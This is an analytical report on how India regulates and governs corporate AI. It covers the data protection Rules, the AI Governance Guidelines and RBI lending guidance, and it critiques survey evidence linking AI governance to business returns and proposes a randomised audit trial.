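The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to companies that handle personal data in digital form, with or without AI. On 13 November 2025 the government issued the detailed Rules and a timetable for the Act itself, according to Chambers and Partners' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Regime Takes Effect*. The tax and law site TaxGuru lists three stages for the Rules:

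| Start | What starts |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, and the set-up of the Data Protection Board (rules 1, 2 and 17–21) |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration and duties of consent managers (rule 4) |
| 13 May 2027 | Notices, security safeguards, breach reports and most other duties (rules 3, 5–16, 22 and 23) |

A consent manager is a registered service through which people give and withdraw consent to the use of their data.

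The duties that most resemble AI governance fall on "Significant Data Fiduciaries", companies that the government singles out, for example because they handle large amounts of sensitive personal data. Once a year, such a company must assess the risks that its use of data poses to people and audit its own compliance with the Act. It must also check that its algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights. The law firm Hogan Lovells says these duties take effect on 13 May 2027. Most companies will never have these duties, and the government can exempt whole classes of company, including start-ups, from the Act's requirements during its first five years.

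A data protection audit also differs from an AI audit. At the bank with the loan assistant, a data protection audit might find salary slips that staff should have deleted years ago, but it could easily miss unfair loan refusals unless the auditors took a broad view of their duty to check software. A steelworks whose AI predicts furnace failures may use no personal data in that system.

ServiceNow wrote in its India release that the Rules came into force in 2025. Only seven of the 23 rules did, and they contain only definitions and arrangements for the Board. The "main compliance burden", as Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* calls it, was still five months from taking effect in December 2026.

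### The AI Governance Guidelines

ServiceNow also misdated the launch of India's AI Governance Guidelines, placing it at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology unveiled them on 5 November 2025, and the official announcement from the Press Information Bureau (2025) described the launch as coming ahead of the summit. Neither error affects the survey's results, but a reader of the release could easily conclude that Indian companies were already working under a full set of new rules.

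The Guidelines don't bind companies. The ministry set up a drafting committee in July 2025 and told it to draw on existing laws. In *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), the law firm AZB & Partners describes the result as a mix of new institutions, voluntary measures and technical tools. Under the Guidelines, companies should obey the laws that already apply to them, adopt voluntary safeguards, give people a way to report harm from AI and publish reports on the risks of their systems. The Guidelines also provide for a national database of AI incidents.

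In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) made the Guidelines sound stricter by writing that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". In the same release, it described them as principle-based rather than prescriptive, with enforcement left to each sector's regulators. A company that deployed a high-risk system without testing it would therefore face a penalty only if it broke another law or a regulator's rule. For many companies outside finance, the Guidelines are thus a statement of good practice.

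### The Reserve Bank's advice and its binding rules

The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, supervises banks and non-bank lenders. It formed a committee on responsible AI in December 2024 and published the committee's report in August 2025, according to Khaitan & Co's *FREE-AI Committee Report*. FREE-AI stands for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. The committee, chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharyya, made 26 recommendations, including that institutions have a board-approved AI policy, an inventory of AI systems updated every six months, and audits that become stricter as the risk rises. Publishing these proposals did not oblige any lender to follow them.

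The Reserve Bank turned some of these ideas into guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* reports that the guidance covers banks, non-bank lenders and credit information companies, among others. Under the guidance, institutions should have every model independently checked, even if the supplier has already certified it. A committee of the board should approve high-risk models, and people should be able to override AI systems or switch them off. The Reserve Bank said further requirements for AI might follow, but gave no date.

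The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, a draft issued in June 2026, defines "model" broadly. A spreadsheet for pricing loans counts as a model if its output determines what interest a customer pays, so a lender can't avoid the guidance by calling its AI a tool. However, the draft almost always uses "should" when describing what institutions are to do, and the Reserve Bank's binding Directions prevail where the two conflict.

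An earlier draft covered only credit models but said that lenders "shall" have a board-approved policy for managing the risks of those models, according to PSU Watch's *RBI proposes regulatory principles for management of model risks in credit*. The Reserve Bank's later draft covers all models and uses softer wording. Supervisors may still ask an institution why it ignored the guidance, and many lenders will probably treat it as more than a suggestion.

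The binding Directions deal mostly with lending, data and information technology in general. One of the few rules on how an algorithm behaves applies to loan marketplaces that work with several lenders. The Reserve Bank of India's (2025) credit Directions for non-bank lenders require each lender to ensure that the marketplace treats similar borrowers consistently when matching them with lenders, and documents its method.

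The Reserve Bank is also working on rules for data. ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026) reported in July on a draft that would require every regulated institution to have a board-level data governance committee. This could matter for AI because a model trained on inconsistent customer records may fail even if staff carefully test the software around it.

The Reserve Bank's model guidance doesn't cover stockbrokers or insurers, which have their own regulators. The securities regulator, SEBI, published a consultation paper in 2025 on guidelines for the responsible use of AI in securities markets, but a consultation paper creates no duties. The Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India regulates insurers, so a group that owns a bank, a broker and an insurer may have to satisfy three regulators about very similar software.

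### One lender and one agent

Suppose a non-bank lender with assets of 8 billion rupees buys an AI agent to handle loan applications from its app. The agent collects documents, fetches the credit report, decides on small loans by itself and passes larger ones to a loan officer. This meets the Reserve Bank's definition of digital lending, so the binding credit Directions apply.

Before it buys anything, the lender must have a board-approved credit policy that covers digital lending. If the supplier acts on the lender's behalf, for instance by finding borrowers or helping to assess them, the lender must check the supplier's technical ability, data protection and fairness to borrowers, sign a contract that sets out each side's duties, and review the supplier's conduct from time to time. If the lender only licenses the software and runs it itself, the FREE-AI committee would not count that as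 outsourcing, and the lender's internal policies apply. The June draft advises the lender to investigate the supplier in this case too, and to secure a contractual right to audit the model.

According to Conventus Law, the lender must collect only the data it needs, with the borrower's explicit consent and an auditable trail. It must obtain at least the borrower's age, occupation and income, and keep these on record for audit. An auditor can then see what the lender knew about an applicant, but the requirement doesn't cover the agent's reasons for a decision. The FREE-AI committee thought the duty to keep credit assessments auditable "can be made to apply" to AI, which suggests its members didn't think the existing wording settled the matter.

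Testing before launch has the most detailed advice and the fewest compulsory rules. The Reserve Bank advises the lender to have the agent checked by someone who had no part in developing it. Its June draft adds that the lender should try the agent on data it has not seen before, feed it abnormal inputs, compare how it treats different groups of customers, and have people deliberately try to make it fail. The credit Directions on assessing borrowers contain no such tests. Even a lender that follows all the advice must decide for itself how many old applications to test the agent on, which groups to compare and how many wrong refusals to accept.

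The FREE-AI committee gave credit decisions as an example of high-risk AI, so the board's risk committee should approve the agent before it goes live. But the lender assigns the risk level itself. If it rated the agent medium risk because the loans are small, a manager could approve it instead.

Once the agent is live, the lender must give borrowers a statement of the key facts about their loan, and it can't raise anyone's credit limit without an explicit request. The June draft also advises the lender to tell applicants that they are dealing with AI, let them switch to a person, have a "kill switch", and have people regularly review the agent's decisions. The committee suggested checking a sample, for example 1%, to catch a model that is slowly getting worse. If the agent decides 20,000 applications a month, staff would check 200 of them at that rate.

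The Reserve Bank of India's *Cybersecurity, Technology* (2026) Directions, issued in July, include a section on information-systems audits for non-bank lenders of this size and a separate chapter of baseline security requirements for lenders below 5 billion rupees. An information-systems audit may establish who changed the agent's settings and whether the records are safe. To assess whether the agent's refusals were sound, the lender would need the AI audit that the committee recommended, which covers the data, the model and the decisions. The committee wanted outside auditors to do this for high-risk systems, but the lender is free to decline.

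The lender must have details of its complaints procedure on its website, with a link to the Reserve Bank's own complaints system. This helps an applicant whom the agent wrongly refuses only if she suspects a mistake. If the agent misread her salary slip, she may assume that she earns too little.

### What the central bank's survey found

The Reserve Bank of India ran two surveys for its committee in early 2025. Its supervision department sent a short questionnaire to 612 banks, non-bank lenders and other institutions that together held nearly 90% of the sector's assets. Its fintech department surveyed 76 institutions and technology companies in more depth, then interviewed the technology or data chiefs of 55 of them.

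Only 127 of the 612 institutions, or 20.8%, were using or developing AI. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks used it, and under 10% of the larger ones did. Among the 171 non-bank lenders, 27% used it. The definition of AI was broad and included simple rule-based models that don't learn from data.

The Reserve Bank then reported what the AI users did to control their systems. The numbers of institutions are calculated from its percentages.

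| Practice | Share of the 127 AI users | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining of models | 37% | about 47 |
| Checks for bias and fairness, during development only | 35% | about 44 |
| Human involvement in decisions | 28% | about 36 |
| Monitoring for drift | 21% | about 27 |
| Audit logs | 18% | about 23 |
| Tools that help explain a model's output | 15% | about 19 |
| Regular audits | 14% | about 18 |
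| Real-time monitoring of performance | 14% | about 18 |
| Set procedures for reducing bias | 10% | about 13 |

Drift occurs when the world changes after a model is trained and its predictions get worse. A model trained when most applicants had salaried jobs may be less accurate for delivery riders. Roughly four in five AI users weren't monitoring for drift, and most users that tested for bias apparently stopped once the system was in use.

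One-third of respondents, mainly large banks, had some framework for board-level AI oversight. A quarter had formal processes for dealing with AI failures. The Reserve Bank doesn't make clear which respondents these fractions cover. A third of all 612 would be 204 institutions, more than the 127 that used AI, so the base was probably either those 127 or the 76 in the second survey.

The 14% for regular audits is hard to reconcile with ServiceNow's 22% if its item is read strictly. On that reading, at most 14% of these AI users would have counted towards the 22% in early 2025, although one would expect more checks than average in their sector. Practice may have improved in the following year, and the mostly larger organisations in ServiceNow's sample may do better. Alternatively, many of its respondents may have said yes without having all three processes.

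The committee is a little inconsistent about the risk of credit underwriting, which made up 13.7% (about 80) of the 583 AI applications in use or under development. Its description of the survey lists underwriting among functions that "typically involved lower risks", but its recommendations class it as high risk. The high-risk classification seems right, because wrongly refusing a loan can deprive someone of a home or a business.

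### What a regulator can find out

The Reserve Bank has a list of the institutions it supervises, so it can report how much of the sector its survey covered and include institutions that don't use AI. ServiceNow has published no information on how much of the sector its Indian sample covered or on companies without AI. The Reserve Bank also gave the number of AI users behind its percentages and, unlike ServiceNow, it does not sell governance software. Its inspectors can visit an institution and ask for the audit report that a manager said existed, which no survey firm can do.

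But the committee doesn't describe any such check of these answers. Institutions reported on themselves, as in ServiceNow's survey, but to a regulator that can penalise them. Some may have exaggerated their controls, left out an AI system to avoid questions about it, or not known that a supplier's software contained one. The Reserve Bank could ask follow-up questions in its interviews with 55 technology and data chiefs, but those answers were also self-reported.

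The survey also gives a small co-operative bank the same weight as a national one. Since the large banks were the main users of AI, customers were much more likely to encounter it than the 20.8% figure suggests. The answers date from the first half of 2025, when most of these institutions were still using simple models and chatbots, so they are weak evidence of how lenders control AI agents now. Repeating the survey after the December guidance would be an inexpensive way to learn whether advice changes what lenders do.

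### Voluntary or binding rules

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the ministry behind the Guidelines, said at their launch that the focus was on using existing laws, according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines*. A lender that leaks salary slips or cheats a borrower can break the law whether a clerk or an AI agent was responsible, so on this view a separate AI law would mostly add paperwork. The Guidelines, as quoted in EY's *AI governance guidelines*, favour "minimizing regulatory burdens" and relying on voluntary commitments. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, also stressed flexibility and "sandboxes", where companies can test new systems under controlled conditions.

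Delaying the use of AI can also harm borrowers. Sanjay Malhotra, the governor of the Reserve Bank, told bankers in August 2026 that AI can approve loans that people would have turned down, as reported in TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. If an expensive testing requirement keeps a small lender from using such a system, the borrowers it would have accepted go without loans, and no count of AI harms includes them. But Malhotra also said in the same speech that the bank, not the algorithm, would answer for decisions (Raj, 2026, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*).

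Bhattacharyya's committee argued for firmer rules, but only for finance. It responded to the argument that light regulation helps innovation by saying that some significant risks "can only be mitigated by having an appropriate framework". It also found gaps in the existing rules that Krishnan's argument relies on. For example, the outsourcing rules don't explicitly cover AI used by a lender's contractors, and the consumer protection circulars don't specifically address AI. Panda reports in *Benefits of AI should not overshadow prudent risk management* that M. Rajeshwar Rao, speaking as a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, also called for strong governance and measured adoption. Neither he nor the committee proposed a general AI law for every industry.

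The survey is the best evidence for the view that few companies test their AI unless they have to, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The institutions were already subject to general rules on audits and IT controls, and only 14% of those using AI audited it regularly, so general rules evidently weren't enough. A duty specific to AI might work better, or it might produce a yearly document that nobody reads. Some institutions may also have reasonably decided that a simple system, such as a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours, didn't need an audit.

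In the second survey, 85% of respondents said they needed a regulatory framework. The interviews suggest that many wanted guidance on practical questions, such as whether they could use outside language models or send data abroad, so the figure does not necessarily show support for binding rules such as compulsory audits.

Voluntary measures may also become harder to avoid with time. Probir Roy Chowdhury, a partner at the law firm JSA, expects them to "soon become the baseline" for safe AI, according to IBTimes India's *MeitY launches India's AI Governance Guidance with 'Do No Harm' principle*. Large customers could speed this up by refusing to buy from suppliers that can't show test results. A lender to individuals would face much less of this pressure, because its borrowers have no practical way to ask for such results.

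The committee's proposal on liability lies between the two positions. A lender would always have to compensate customers for losses caused by its AI. If it had carried out audits, tried to break its own systems and reported incidents, supervisors would normally let it correct a first failure before penalising it. They would not be lenient about repeated failures or gross negligence. This would give lenders a reason to test without prescribing every test, but it depends on supervisors finding out about failures and on lenders believing that supervisors will penalise those who skip the checks.

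## Whether companies that govern AI get better results

Indian law gives most companies little reason to test their AI, but ServiceNow implies a commercial one, that Indian companies would earn more from AI if they governed it better. ServiceNow argues that the Pacesetters, the organisations that score highest on its index, govern AI better than others: 69% build trust and transparency into AI processes from the outset, against 16% of the rest. The Pacesetters also report high returns on AI, averaging 160% worldwide and 149% in the Asia-Pacific region.

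Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false. In its India release, ServiceNow lists strong governance as only one of four things the regional Pacesetters have built, along with connected systems, trusted data and enterprise-wide workflows. Struble and Lichtenberg report wide gaps on many other practices too:

| What organisations do | Pacesetters | Others | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
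| Attract, hire and keep AI talent | 68% | 10% | 58 |
| Build in trust and transparency from the outset | 69% | 16% | 53 |
| Provide ongoing AI training | 57% | 4% | 53 |
| Integrate data before using AI at scale | 64% | 14% | 50 |
| Communicate their AI vision to the whole organisation | 71% | 29% | 42 |
| Run autonomous workflows | 36% | 2% | 34 |

As with autonomous workflows, comparing Pacesetters with everyone else can't show which practices raise returns. The gap between the two groups is slightly wider for hiring AI specialists than for governance, and Diana David of ServiceNow called talent the biggest gap. In its Singapore release, ServiceNow instead stresses redesigning work. Singapore companies that had rebuilt their processes around AI were nearly four times as likely to report significant productivity gains as those that had added AI to existing processes.

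### A link partly built into the index

ServiceNow selects Pacesetters by their total score, which already includes points for governance and for value creation. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each company was strong or weak on each of the seven pillars, and companies strong on at least five pillars counted as Pacesetters. About 23% of companies would qualify, close to the real 21%. Among these Pacesetters, 76% would be strong on governance, compared with 42% of other companies, and the percentages for value creation would be the same. Pacesetters would seem to govern AI better and get more value from it, even though the two results were independent.

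The real gap on trust and transparency is wider than the one the coins produce, so it probably has another cause too, which may be good management. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 are well run and each earns a 100% return on its AI, while the other 50 are badly run and earn nothing. Forty of the well-run companies govern their AI, as do 10 of the badly run ones. Governance has no effect in this example, yet the companies that have it earn 80% on average and the rest earn 20%.

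Wealth and industry can also explain why companies that govern AI get better results. A rich company can pay for both an audit team and better software. In 2025, Kotu and colleagues classed 32% of technology organisations as Pacesetters, against 21% in heavy manufacturing, the next highest industry. Technology companies may simply have more uses for AI and more staff who know how to check it. Success may also come before governance, since a company that has already profited from AI has more money to spend on governing it and more to lose if it fails.

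### Returns as executives report them

On the usual definition, a return of 149% means that for every 100 rupees a company spent on AI, it got back the 100 and another 149. ServiceNow's releases and web pages don't give an average return for India or for organisations outside the Pacesetter group, so readers can't tell how much more the Pacesetters earn.

SAP's 2026 survey put the return on AI for Indian companies at 22%, with 39% projected, according to Business Minutes' *India Emerges as Global Leader in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026). SAP's survey and the one that reported a 149% return for Pacesetters probably measured returns differently. If 23% of Indian companies were Pacesetters, as in the region as a whole, and earned 149%, the others would have to lose about 16% on their AI for the average to be 22%. But 74% of the companies in SAP's survey were satisfied with their returns.

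Many executives may not have firm figures to report. In the 2025 edition of ServiceNow's survey, only 49% of Pacesetters and 25% of others strongly agreed that they had a defined set of metrics for the return on AI. In NTT DATA's *ServiceNow Insight and Vision Report 2026/27* (2026), a survey of over 350 ServiceNow clients, 47% described their demonstrated AI return as anecdotal. In ServiceNow's survey, the same executive rates the company's governance and estimates its returns. Someone with a rosy view of the company will tend to overrate both, which creates a link between them even if the errors are unintentional.

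The claim that Asia-Pacific Pacesetters are "six times more productive" than their peers can hardly refer to output per worker, because a bank with 600 staff would then do the work of a similar bank with 3,600. ServiceNow may mean that Pacesetters are six times as likely to report a large productivity gain, which is a much weaker claim. The forecasts also differ on timing. Struble expects the worldwide return to reach 194% in two years, while ServiceNow's page of worldwide results gives the same forecast for next year.

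### The 2025 profitability model

In 2025, Kotu and colleagues modelled the link between index scores and profitability. They estimated that if every company on the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest companies, became a Pacesetter, combined gross margins would rise by $113 billion, or about $56 million per company. Leadership accounted for 36% of the correlation between index scores and profitability, governance for 30% and spending for 23%.

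The 30% doesn't mean that governance raises profits by 30%, or that it causes 30% of the gain. Kotu and colleagues don't explain how they divided the correlation, but the simplest method uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When an index is the plain average of five pillars,

cov(profit, index) = [cov(profit, pillar 1) + … + cov(profit, pillar 5)] ÷ 5

Governance's share is its own term divided by the sum of all five. The 30% doesn't measure how strong the whole link is, and if that link is weak, governance's part of it is weaker still. The calculation also doesn't separate governance from good management, wealth or industry. If well-run companies have both higher profits and better governance, the governance term will be large even when governance doesn't raise profits.

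The $113 billion estimate depends on a stronger assumption, that a company that raised its score would then earn what today's Pacesetters earn. A survey taken at one point in time can't establish that. The underlying difference in 2025 was also modest, with 83% of Pacesetters and 64% of the other companies saying AI had increased their gross margin. Most companies outside the top group therefore reported a gain without the Pacesetters' governance.

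The model also does not fit well with ServiceNow's later emphasis on talent. If the shares add up to 100%, leadership, governance and spending account for 89% of the correlation, leaving only 11% for all other factors, which would include talent.

### What employees and customers add

ServiceNow surveyed 2,000 employees for the 2026 edition, and their answers provide a limited check on the executives' confidence. The 53% who were unimpressed by their leaders' handling of AI can't all have been hostile to the technology, because 71% of employees thought it improved morale or job satisfaction, compared with 48% of executives. Employees were also more worried than executives about ethics, by 37% to 23%. In the Asia-Pacific region, 40% said they weren't getting enough AI training and 48% cited a lack of AI strategy from their leaders, according to ServiceNow's Australian release.

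These answers can't verify the returns, since few employees know what their company spent on AI or earned from it. ServiceNow doesn't make clear whether the employees worked for the same organisations as the executives, and its releases don't separate Pacesetters' staff from other staff. If Pacesetters' staff were much happier with their leaders, the executives' reports would be more credible. Earlier editions didn't survey employees, so this one can't support ServiceNow's claim that the gap between leaders' and teams' views is growing.

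ServiceNow supplements the survey with customer stories. In one, the Salvation Army Australia built rules for responsible use into Goldie, an assistant that answers employees' questions. ServiceNow reports that Goldie has resolved 90% of queries without escalation and saved nearly 2,700 hours, roughly what one and a half full-time employees work in a year. The story includes no figure from before the launch, no comparison with similar staff who didn't have Goldie, and no explanation of how the hours were counted. A query might also count as resolved without escalation if the employee gave up after a wrong answer. Above all, nobody tried the assistant without the rules, so readers can't separate their effect from that of the software.

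Standard Chartered's story gives forecasts, not results: the bank expects its redesigned process for new staff to reduce hiring managers' effort by 35% and raise productivity in its personnel teams by about 20%. ServiceNow attributes the expected gains to redesigning the work and says little about testing or auditing. Vijay Kotu, ServiceNow's chief analytics officer, sets a higher standard in the company's *5 ways AI innovation leaders beat competition*: "Without value measurement, AI is just an interesting and expensive science experiment."

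### Data breaches in India

IBM's yearly study of data breaches comes closer to separating companies by their AI governance. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have had a breach and estimates what it cost them. IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) reports an average of 255 million rupees. Security testing, in which people try to break into a company's own systems, reduced the cost most, by 24.7 million rupees. Proactive threat hunting came second and AI governance technology third. IBM's release doesn't include a figure for AI governance technology, but since it ranked third, it saved at most 24.7 million rupees, about a tenth of the average cost.

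Shadow AI, AI that staff use without their employer's approval, added 17.9 million rupees to the cost of a breach. Business Today's *India's average data breach cost hits Rs220 million in 2025* (2025) reported the same amount a year earlier, when the average breach cost 220 million rupees. That could be a coincidence, but it is odd because the two estimates come from different groups of companies.

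The Indian groups are probably very small. About 9% of the 600 organisations in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* were Indian, or about 54. Nearly 60% of these had no finished AI governance policy. Of the roughly 22 that did, 34% used AI governance technology, which is seven or eight companies. If the 2026 group was similar, one expensive breach could easily change the ranking.

IBM's worldwide 2025 study linked AI governance technology to breach costs about $192,000 below the average, and AI governance policies to costs about $147,000 below it. IBM examined each factor in isolation, so the two savings can't be added together. Companies with the technology may also have larger security teams. Employee training was linked to almost the same saving as the technology, at $192,000. IBM, which sells security and governance products, warns that its sampling wasn't scientific, that margins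 of error don't apply and that the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes.

The study can't show whether governance prevents breaches, because every organisation in it had a breach. An IBM executive nevertheless said in the 2026 India release that organisations with AI and strong governance were better placed "to fend off cyberattacks". The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked AI governance policies, but this is hard to interpret without the share among organisations that had no incident. If 68% of those also lacked policies, there would be no visible link between policies and incidents. If only 40% did, the odds of an incident would be about three times as high without a policy, though other differences between the companies might explain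 that.

Breach costs also leave out much of what AI governance is for. If the bank's loan assistant wrongly rejected every applicant from one district but leaked no data, the bank would have no breach to report.

### Failures that became public

Public records of AI failures cover a wider range of harm. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents since 2020 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports from around the world. They searched the reports for signs of monitoring, disclosure and other controls. Organisations had detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the rest to light.

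Of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty in the European Union's AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others. This is weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it appears, because Mumtaz and colleagues used the method of detection as one of their signs of compliance, so incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring were bound to rate well on compliance. They also point out that companies with internal monitoring may be better governed in general, and that the database probably misses many incidents that companies catch and fix quietly.

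That last problem limits any study of public failures. A company may have few incidents in the database because its tests prevent them, or because it has no tests and nobody notices its mistakes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that records are also hard to compare because they differ in what they count as an incident and how they classify it. A record of an Indian lender's failure would be useful evidence only if it included what the lender had tested, what the tests missed and how many similar systems had worked properly.

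### Whether tests and audits find faults

There is better evidence that testing can find faults. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes two cases. In the Gender Shades study of 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial-analysis systems on a diverse set of faces and found bias. IBM then released more diverse training data and improved its algorithms. Outside researchers and Twitter's own team later confirmed that the company's image-cropping software favoured white faces. Both cases show that an outside check can reveal a fault and lead to changes, but they are famous because the checks found something, so they don't show how often an ordinary audit finds a fault.

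A 2025 pilot in Singapore involved more ordinary business software. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 16 specialist firms tested generative AI applications from 17 organisations, including a customer-service chatbot, a summariser of medical reports and a tool that drafts emails for wealth managers. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live. The pilot shows that outside firms can test such systems, but it had no comparison group of untested applications, so it can't show how much harm the testing prevented.

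The study with the strongest design is about pollution audits in Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants that the state already required to have audits. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also linked these auditors' pay to accuracy.

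In the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, and average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Both groups had audits, so the experiment didn't test how auditing compares with no auditing.

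The experiment suggests that a yes in ServiceNow's survey may not show that a company's AI is well audited. A company that pays a friendly auditor to approve its AI every year could truthfully say that it has an audit process. But the pollution result may not apply to AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that exceeded the limits, whereas an Indian company outside finance may face no penalty after a bad AI audit. Measuring a chimney's smoke a second time is also much easier than agreeing on what counts as a fair loan decision.

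### What governance costs

Testing takes skilled people away from other work. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports that the Singapore pilot took "hundreds of hours" of effort. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the pilot needed human experts at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results. A large bank can spare these people more easily than a lender with 40 employees.

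A strict audit can also create too much work after launch. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that flags possibly biased decisions for a person to review. Reviewers get swamped and start to second-guess sound decisions if the threshold is too strict, and they miss harm if it is too lax. A lender with 20,000 applications a month would have to review 2,000 of them at a threshold that flags 10%. The paper also found that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, so each lender would have to tune its own.

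Delaying an AI system to test it also costs money. Suppose that tests cost the bank 3 million rupees and postpone its loan assistant by two months, and that the assistant would have saved 2 million a month. Testing therefore costs 7 million in total. If a serious fault would cost the bank 100 million and the tests would catch half of such faults, testing pays only when the chance of a serious fault is above 14% (7 ÷ 50). This calculation covers only the bank's own losses. The harm to a borrower who is wrongly denied a home loan may never appear in the bank's accounts, so a test that loses the bank money may still be worth requiring.

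Some audits change very little. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of certain AI hiring tools, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller found at least 17 among the same companies. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* says that companies also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. A company can avoid the audit by deciding that its software doesn't substantially assist in hiring.

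### A study that could isolate the effect

None of these studies isolates the effect of AI governance on results in Indian companies. The easiest improvement would be for ThoughtLab to reanalyse its survey answers by comparing companies of the same size and industry that have similar scores on the other pillars but different governance scores. That would remove some of the misleading differences between companies, but it would not correct for the executives' optimism.

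A randomised trial would be much more convincing. The Reserve Bank could recruit lenders about to launch an AI system for loan applications and randomly choose half of them for independent testing before launch. All the lenders would keep their existing checks, so the trial wouldn't reduce anyone's protection. As in Gujarat, the organisers would assign the testers and pay them from a central pool. A year later, reviewers who didn't know which lenders had received the extra tests would count the wrong refusals and wrong approvals in a random sample of each lender's decisions. Accountants would measure costs, delays and returns from the lenders' books.

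The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of systems with a serious fault from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably detecting a fall from 20% to 10% would take 196 systems in each group, or nearly 400 in all. The Reserve Bank's 2025 survey found 583 AI applications in use or under development at only 127 institutions, and few of those applications would have been loan systems awaiting launch. With one system from each of 127 lenders, the trial could reliably detect only a much larger fall, from 20% to about 4%. Counting errors in individual loan decisions would make smaller effects easier to detect, because each lender would supply hundreds of results instead of one.
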